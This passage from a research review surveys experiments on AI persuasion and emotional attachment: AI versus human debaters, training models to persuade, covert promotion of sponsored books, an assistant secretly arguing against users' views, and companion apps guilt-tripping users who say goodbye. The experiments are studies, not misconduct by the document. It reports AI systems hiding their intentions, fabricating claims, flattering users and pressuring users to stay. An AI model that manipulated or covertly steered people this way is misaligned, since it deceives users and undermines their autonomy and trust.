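Three of the experiments used the usual before-and-after ratings, on UK policy proposals. The conversations were typed and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to lead with facts and evidence.

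The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance against the AI. Before the main experiments, they held a three-week elimination tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted for the policy positions they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same positions. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI.

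| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
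| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching was unusually extensive. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. The last two rows of the table come from slightly different calculations. The debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. About half of that improvement came from a 1.0-point rise in the debaters' own effect, which is small enough to be chance.

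The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, since an average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI led on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

The lead was also much larger with people who initially opposed the proposal. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. Some of this difference must arise because people who already agree strongly can't agree much more. But a preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, reports a similar asymmetry. Conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs but did not increase it, even when the AI was trying to.

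### An AI slowed to human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each. The AI averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words. The models kept missing the word limit, so the researchers reset it daily. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already completed, the new limit was

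(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

A model that had averaged 60 words by the halfway point would get a limit of (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words for the rest.

At this pace the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by a little over half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

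Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply. This explanation is convincing, and it counts against the idea that the AI won by reading emotions better or being warmer. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

The number of claims does not fully explain this result, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54 per cent increase, so they must have made four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many in messages of about the same length, but only tied with the debaters. Either the extra claims added little persuasion in such short messages, or the debaters had some other advantage that offset them.

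The experiment also can't show how persuasive an AI could be by appealing to emotion, because every AI in it had instructions to argue from information.

None of the four experiments involved speech, but the result suggests that the AI's advantage would be smaller there if it comes mostly from sending 300 words while a person is still typing 50. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, and an AI that spoke much faster would be hard to follow, so both sides would talk at about the same rate. Canvassers and debaters are also used to speaking, and in the experiments they had to type, with pasting disabled. On the other hand, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so the humans might not gain much from being seen and heard. A tie at human speed also means that the AI was as persuasive as champions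 who had weeks to prepare.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to lead with facts came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers then varied nearly everything else about the persuader.

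Persuasiveness rose slowly with model scale, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. If that trend held, doubling a 12-point effect through scale alone would take 10^(12/1.59), or about 35 million, times as much computation. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the trend shows no sign of an approaching jump in persuasiveness from bigger models.

Post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text, made more difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between developers. It compared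 seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, which bears on Barnes's argument that imitation and easily collected feedback would make persuasion easy to learn. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from their first experiment had no detectable effect on persuasiveness. For feedback, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method added 2.3 points for open models. With it, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points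 to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

Barnes seems to have been right about feedback and perhaps wrong about imitation, although the models copied other AI conversations rather than the good human examples she had in mind. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that a company had already post-trained. Picking the best of a dozen drafts is a fairly weak way to use feedback, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think a stronger method would do better. Still, training on about 56,000 conversations produced only a modest improvement.

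Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how many people worry that an AI will tailor its arguments to each listener's weaknesses. Giving the model information about the listener made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. But the model received only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A chatbot that someone had talked to about their marriage every evening for a year would have far more information to use.

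Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

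The extra claims were less likely to be true. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But for the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

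Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling one large model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the models' inaccuracy looks like a by-product of packing in many claims. This may be reassuring about why the models persuade, but listeners can still end up believing something false.

### Signatures, donations and books

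Evidence that AI can change what people do is harder to dismiss than evidence that it can change their survey answers. In the two petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Information had earlier been found to be a poor way to get signatures, and almost any other strategy seems to work better. A prompt that combined every technique had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan how they would act, at 21.2, and working up from small commitments, at 20.6. The effects of all eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of one another, which suggests that most of the effect came from being asked at all, patiently and by something that responds to objections.

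The effects looked weaker on a more tedious task. Participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p. The 14.7p difference is well supported, but the claim that the AI was about three times as effective is less certain because the canvassers'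 true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

The AI in this study had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants also found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, including emotional appeal. This makes it harder to attribute the donation result to information alone. But people who have just been persuaded to give may rate everything about the conversation highly, so we can't tell from the scores which technique worked.

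*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a persuader with an undisclosed sponsor. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent ebook readers chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue, in which a fifth of the titles were randomly designated as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The share was 27 per cent with a chatbot that only listed sponsored titles first, and 61 per cent with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

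Disclosure barely helped. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, 56 per cent still chose one, compared with 61 per cent without disclosure, and the difference could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intentions was less effective, with 41 per cent choosing a sponsored book, but only 15 per cent of its users noticed any bias.

These readers do not seem to have been harmed. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored titles at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. When offered $1 in place of the book, people who had talked to a promoting chatbot kept their choice about as often as anybody else, and the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points once they learned about the promotion. The experiment shows that a chatbot can serve its sponsor without the customer noticing, but not that it can sell people something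 they will regret.

None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned acts against a person's own interest. The petitions and donations required too little of people to count as such acts, and ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers try to persuade volunteers to give up their savings.

### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a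 half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much of it the participants gave away.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot in which people were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued it was good for mental health. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.06 after eight weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

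These figures come from different topics and models, so they don't form a single decay curve, but timing matters in all of them. A conversation in the week before a vote could have several times the effect of the same conversation the previous winter. An effect that lasts ten months, even one of 2 points, also makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

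If single conversations fade, a persuader could simply keep talking. A chatbot that people use every day seems ideally placed to do that.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested this idea. They built a general-purpose assistant similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's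 view.

On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, and the true figure could easily be zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. These percentage points count people who changed sides, so they cannot be compared with the attitude-scale points in the other experiments. Velez and colleagues also report shifts on a broader measure, a five-point scale with four steps from end to end. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on this scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which is very close to what Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in Britain. The covert version moved them by 0.05, or about 1 point out of 100, which was only just statistically detectable.

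One reason for the tenfold difference is that many people never heard the argument. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the home screen. Still, 40 per cent finished the experiment without any mention of basic income.

Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did hear it by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people the argument reached:

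0.034 standard deviations ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about five times larger. Poor reach explains roughly a factor of two, and fading over time probably explains part of the rest. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those who heard the argument was about 0.14, though this group is self-selected, so the comparison is only suggestive. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that persuasion by text depends on volume.

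Repetition did not seem to help either. People whose habits gave the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest (about two versus about one), but their opinions changed no more. Both numbers are tiny, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fifty conversations.

Users rated the biased assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that pushed harder would presumably put users off more.

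The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because the instructions were restrained and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade. But it also makes the open conversation look more effective, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If it faded as fast as in the British experiments, the difference between the two methods would be much smaller by the following summer.

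The ebook experiment shows that covert persuasion can work, but those readers had come for a recommendation, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to bring up books. Politics comes up much less often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for advice on how to vote. The people who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

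The cost of getting people's attention also offsets much of the saving from cheap persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that reaching people is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would appeal to campaign managers, but it is not revolutionary.

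Real campaigns also have opponents, but in all these experiments participants heard from only one persuader, and no one argued the other side afterwards. If both parties in an election used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, as in the contest model of Skaperdas and Vaidya. An experiment in which each participant talks to two rival AIs would be fairly easy to run, and researchers would learn more about elections from it than from another contest against debaters.

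Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. If it did, he says, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using AI with visible results. This is too strong, because a shift of a point or two could decide a close election and still be very hard to see in the result. But he is right to be wary of the studies. Persuasion is one of the few tasks without clear right answers where researchers can compare test scores with results outside the laboratory, and for basic income the effect measured in the test was about ten times too high. If this is a reason to discount the persuasion experiments, it is also a reason to discount tests of AI on paid work.

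The discount may be smaller for companion chatbots than for general assistants. An argument about basic income would interrupt someone who opened an assistant to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet. A companion chatbot would have many more chances to persuade, because people open it to talk about themselves, and its influence need not depend on how many facts it can fit into a message.

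## Experiments on empathy and emotional attachment

To persuade people through their emotions, a companion chatbot would have to work out how they feel, make them feel understood and get them attached to it. The attachment would then have to change what they believe or do. Language models do very well on tests of emotional knowledge, and in a large randomised trial, a friendlier model made people somewhat more attached within four weeks. The evidence that attachment gives an AI influence is much weaker, because researchers have mostly studied attachment and persuasion separately.

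### Tests of emotional skill

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In two of the tests, the test-taker reads about a situation and identifies what the person in it is feeling. In the other three, the test-taker chooses the best way to handle an emotion. In one question, a colleague starts crying because he is losing his job, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The five options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him that it is too important to miss. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people.

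The human scores came from the studies that validated the tests, mostly on university students, so the models beat ordinary test-takers rather than therapists or good salespeople. The models may also have seen some questions in training, since several of the tests are online. Memorised answers probably don't fully explain their scores, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and the 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult.

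A more serious limitation is that the tests are multiple choice. In a real conversation, a model has to notice that something is wrong and respond without a list of options. The correct answers also come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score shows that a model knows the textbook response to a crying colleague, which may not be what that colleague wants.

Ratings of free conversation avoid some of these problems. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum received higher empathy ratings than physicians' answers. Doctors replying to strangers on a forum are a fairly weak comparison. Professional canvassers are a stronger one, and participants in the donation experiment described earlier also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers.

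People tend to rate a reply as less empathetic once they learn that an AI wrote it. Labels may not reduce persuasion in the same way, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. People who use companion chatbots generally know they are talking to software, so blind ratings of empathy are a poor guide to whether they will get attached. Trials in which people knowingly talk to an AI for weeks are a better guide.

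### Four weeks of daily conversation

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

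People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, but someone whose month was going badly may still have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

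The randomised comparisons showed small differences. For a given amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed. The lower score may not mean that an expressive voice is harmless or protective, because the engaging voice also increased daily use, to about 6.2 minutes compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use makes people more dependent, adjusting for it hides part of the voice's effect. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1.

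The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a trial that tested attachment more directly, by varying how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. If *h* is the activity at one layer of the model and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues from

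*h* + λ*v*.

A positive λ makes the model joke, claim to have feelings, talk about itself and show interest in the user, while a negative λ makes it cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector keeps working when a user asks the model to behave differently.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ between −1 and 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed UK politics. The table shows the effects, in points, on several ratings from 0 to 100.

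| Rating | Relationship-seeking AI, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking AI also made people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, even though people enjoyed the AI less. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

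At the end, participants could leave at once or spend a little unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a parallel study where people talked to the AI only once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, so some of this was probably politeness.

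Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI less while getting sadder about parting from it, which they see as a sign of dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about 41 per cent of participants liked the AI less over time and 68 per cent got sadder about parting, so about 28 per cent (0.41 × 0.68) would show both trends if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one extra person showed this pattern. This rose to one for every 11 when the relationship-seeking group also discussed emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding group discussed politics.

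Most of the effects on attachment peaked at moderate friendliness (λ = 0.5) and were weaker at λ = 1, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood puts people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so a company could probably increase users' attachment by making its chatbot slightly friendlier.

### Later trials of companionship and abstinence

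Newer trials have had mixed results on how strong these bonds are. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reviews earlier experiments in which an AI companion temporarily eased loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

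Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the block ended, although only 442 people answered that survey.

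This supports the suspicion that AI use can make people lonelier, but attachment was probably not the reason. About 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone devoted to an AI companion.

An AI could also gain influence by making conversation with other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants talked every other day for three weeks to an AI that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no AI. If flattery makes talking to friends feel like more effort, people may less often discuss a chatbot's advice with friends who might have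 argued against it.

### Guilt at the goodbye

Some companion apps already put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, with a GPT model playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to this goodbye from each platform and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some exploited the fear of missing out by hinting at a reward for staying. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

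This is a clearer case of manipulation than the insurance chatbot, which at least gave the widower a true reason to buy a policy. A chatbot that pretends to be hurt gives the user no good reason to stay. It relies on the same politeness that may have led people to say goodbye to even the coldest version in the British trial. But staying for another minute is a small concession, and a tactic that keeps people talking may not change their minds.

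Some evidence suggests that guilt is bad at changing minds. In the Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, and told the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's policy views or willingness to act, though the manipulative version did better on a few measures in finance and health.

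Beliefs tended to change less in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it mainly on people who were already resisting. The participants had also only just met the AI, and an appeal to guilt might work much better from a companion someone has confided in for a year. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

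### From feeling heard to being steered

The British trial gives some reason to doubt that people who feel understood are also easier to influence. Relationship-seeking AI raised ratings of feeling understood by 10.3 points but reliance on the AI by only 2.7. Reliance was the rating closest to influence, because it included whether people had acted on the AI's advice or used its information. Emotional topics had the opposite pattern, with a small effect on feeling understood and a large one on reliance. Part of the reason must be that people can act on advice about a marriage the same evening, but not on an argument about national politics.

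Superficial warmth, a very weak substitute for a relationship, may even make an AI less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. A version that added greetings, praise and emojis was less persuasive than a neutral version. Explaining the arguments through people's jobs or hobbies also made the assistant less persuasive. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but no better than the neutral version.

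Chatbots can also influence people without being especially likeable. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people discussed charitable giving with one of eight chatbots that differed in personality. The pessimistic ones lowered people's mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent, yet people tended to give more after talking to them. But people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, which may mean that trust still helps or only that trusting people are more generous.

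*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that was trying to change their judgements and others with one that was not. The first chatbot changed their judgements considerably, though people liked the two equally. The effect was larger two weeks later, whereas the effects in the political experiments faded. This increase needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

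These results show that an AI can persuade people without winning their affection, but in most of the conversations people were talking to an AI they did not already know. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as people get to know a chatbot. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People felt closer to it each day and became more willing to take its advice. They also came to see it as more competent and more useful, which could explain their greater willingness just as well as closeness could.

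Closeness may not have been essential to the AI's influence. Some participants had a version that remembered earlier conversations, and they felt no closer to it than people whose AI remembered nothing. But in a final task, they accepted more of its plausible suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. This result was exploratory, and there was no such difference for impossible suggestions.

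*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to linking a bond with a change of belief. A chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the mistake. All three corrections worked about equally well on average. People who felt more connected to Drew changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction.

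One would expect this pattern if a bond with a chatbot gives it influence specific to that chatbot. But Drew corrected only about 40 people, and the experimenters measured how connected those people felt rather than randomising it. Someone who warms to a chatbot within 15 minutes may be agreeable in general, and might accept Drew's corrections for that reason. People also have little at stake in their beliefs about spinach, and Drew was moving them towards the truth.

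### The missing link

No published experiment seems to have randomly made some people more attached to an AI and then measured how far that AI could change their opinions or behaviour. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's findings from nearly 100,000 participants, but treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities with separate results. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues measured both trust in AI and political attitudes, but it used an ordinary assistant that was not set up to form a bond with users.

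The trial by Kirk and colleagues may already have collected the data. Each week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those assigned to politics rated their support for a policy before and after the AI argued for it. The researchers left their analysis of influence for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

That analysis should be able to detect a large effect of attachment but could miss a small one. About 800 people had a relationship-seeking AI and another 800 a relationship-avoiding one. Suppose that changes in a moral judgement on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two groups in a single week, it would have to be about

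2.8 × 20 × √(2/800) = 2.8 points.

Combining several weeks would help. The AI's lead over coached champion debaters was 4.1 points, and this trial would probably detect an effect of friendliness that large.

The effect may be smaller, because the steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. On tests of whether a model tells people what they want to hear, its score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than in the trial. A very agreeable companion may strengthen people's existing opinions and rarely try to change them. To change its users' minds, a company would have to make the companion disagree with them sometimes, which might make them less fond of it.

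## Emotional influence in AI products already in use

The trials did not show how much influence an AI gains when people grow attached to it. Products in use can't show this either, because their users choose what to talk to and for how long. But these products do show how common such attachments are and what has happened in some of the worst cases.

### How many people use AI for company or comfort

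*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and 4 per cent said they used them for companionship. Other surveys found much higher figures, including one in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, and two British surveys, one in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and one in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people.

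| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew | US adults under 30 | Emotional support | about 20% |
| Pew | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses in six months | 27% |
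| AISI | UK adults | Emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| AISI | UK adults | Emotional purposes every week | 8% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults | Ever tried an AI companion | 20% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | Aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Elon survey's seven personal uses include amusing oneself, which 66 per cent of the people it counted had done. Only 20 per cent of them had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, and 20 per cent of the survey's 27 per cent is 5.4 per cent, close to Pew's figure.

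The British figures are probably too high. Enock and Margetts recruited from an online panel in which 93 per cent of people had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent of the British public in an Ipsos study they cite. AISI had 2,028 respondents, the same number as took part in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They may be the same people, who had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month.

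About one adult in 20 in these two countries probably uses AI regularly for company, and perhaps twice as many sometimes use it for comfort or personal advice. The shares are higher among young people.

Most of these ties seem fairly weak. In the Elon survey, 31 per cent of companion users called their AI a friend, but 36 per cent wouldn't miss talking to it about personal matters at all, and 24 per cent would miss it a lot. Eleven per cent said they would rather talk to AI than to friends and family. In most of the countries Gallup covered, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

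In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI companions were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both the loneliness and the AI use.

Surveys provide less evidence on whether an attachment changes anybody's mind. In the Elon survey, 39 per cent of companion users had told an AI things they wouldn't tell other people, and 11 per cent (about 3 per cent of all adult internet users) had used one to explore whom or what to vote for. More than a third said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 6 per cent said it sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people.

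*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another Elon survey, in which 22 per cent of US chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. The true figure could be lower, because some people will call an annoying answer manipulative, or higher, because others won't notice real manipulation, just as few readers in the ebook experiment noticed that a chatbot was hiding its sponsor.

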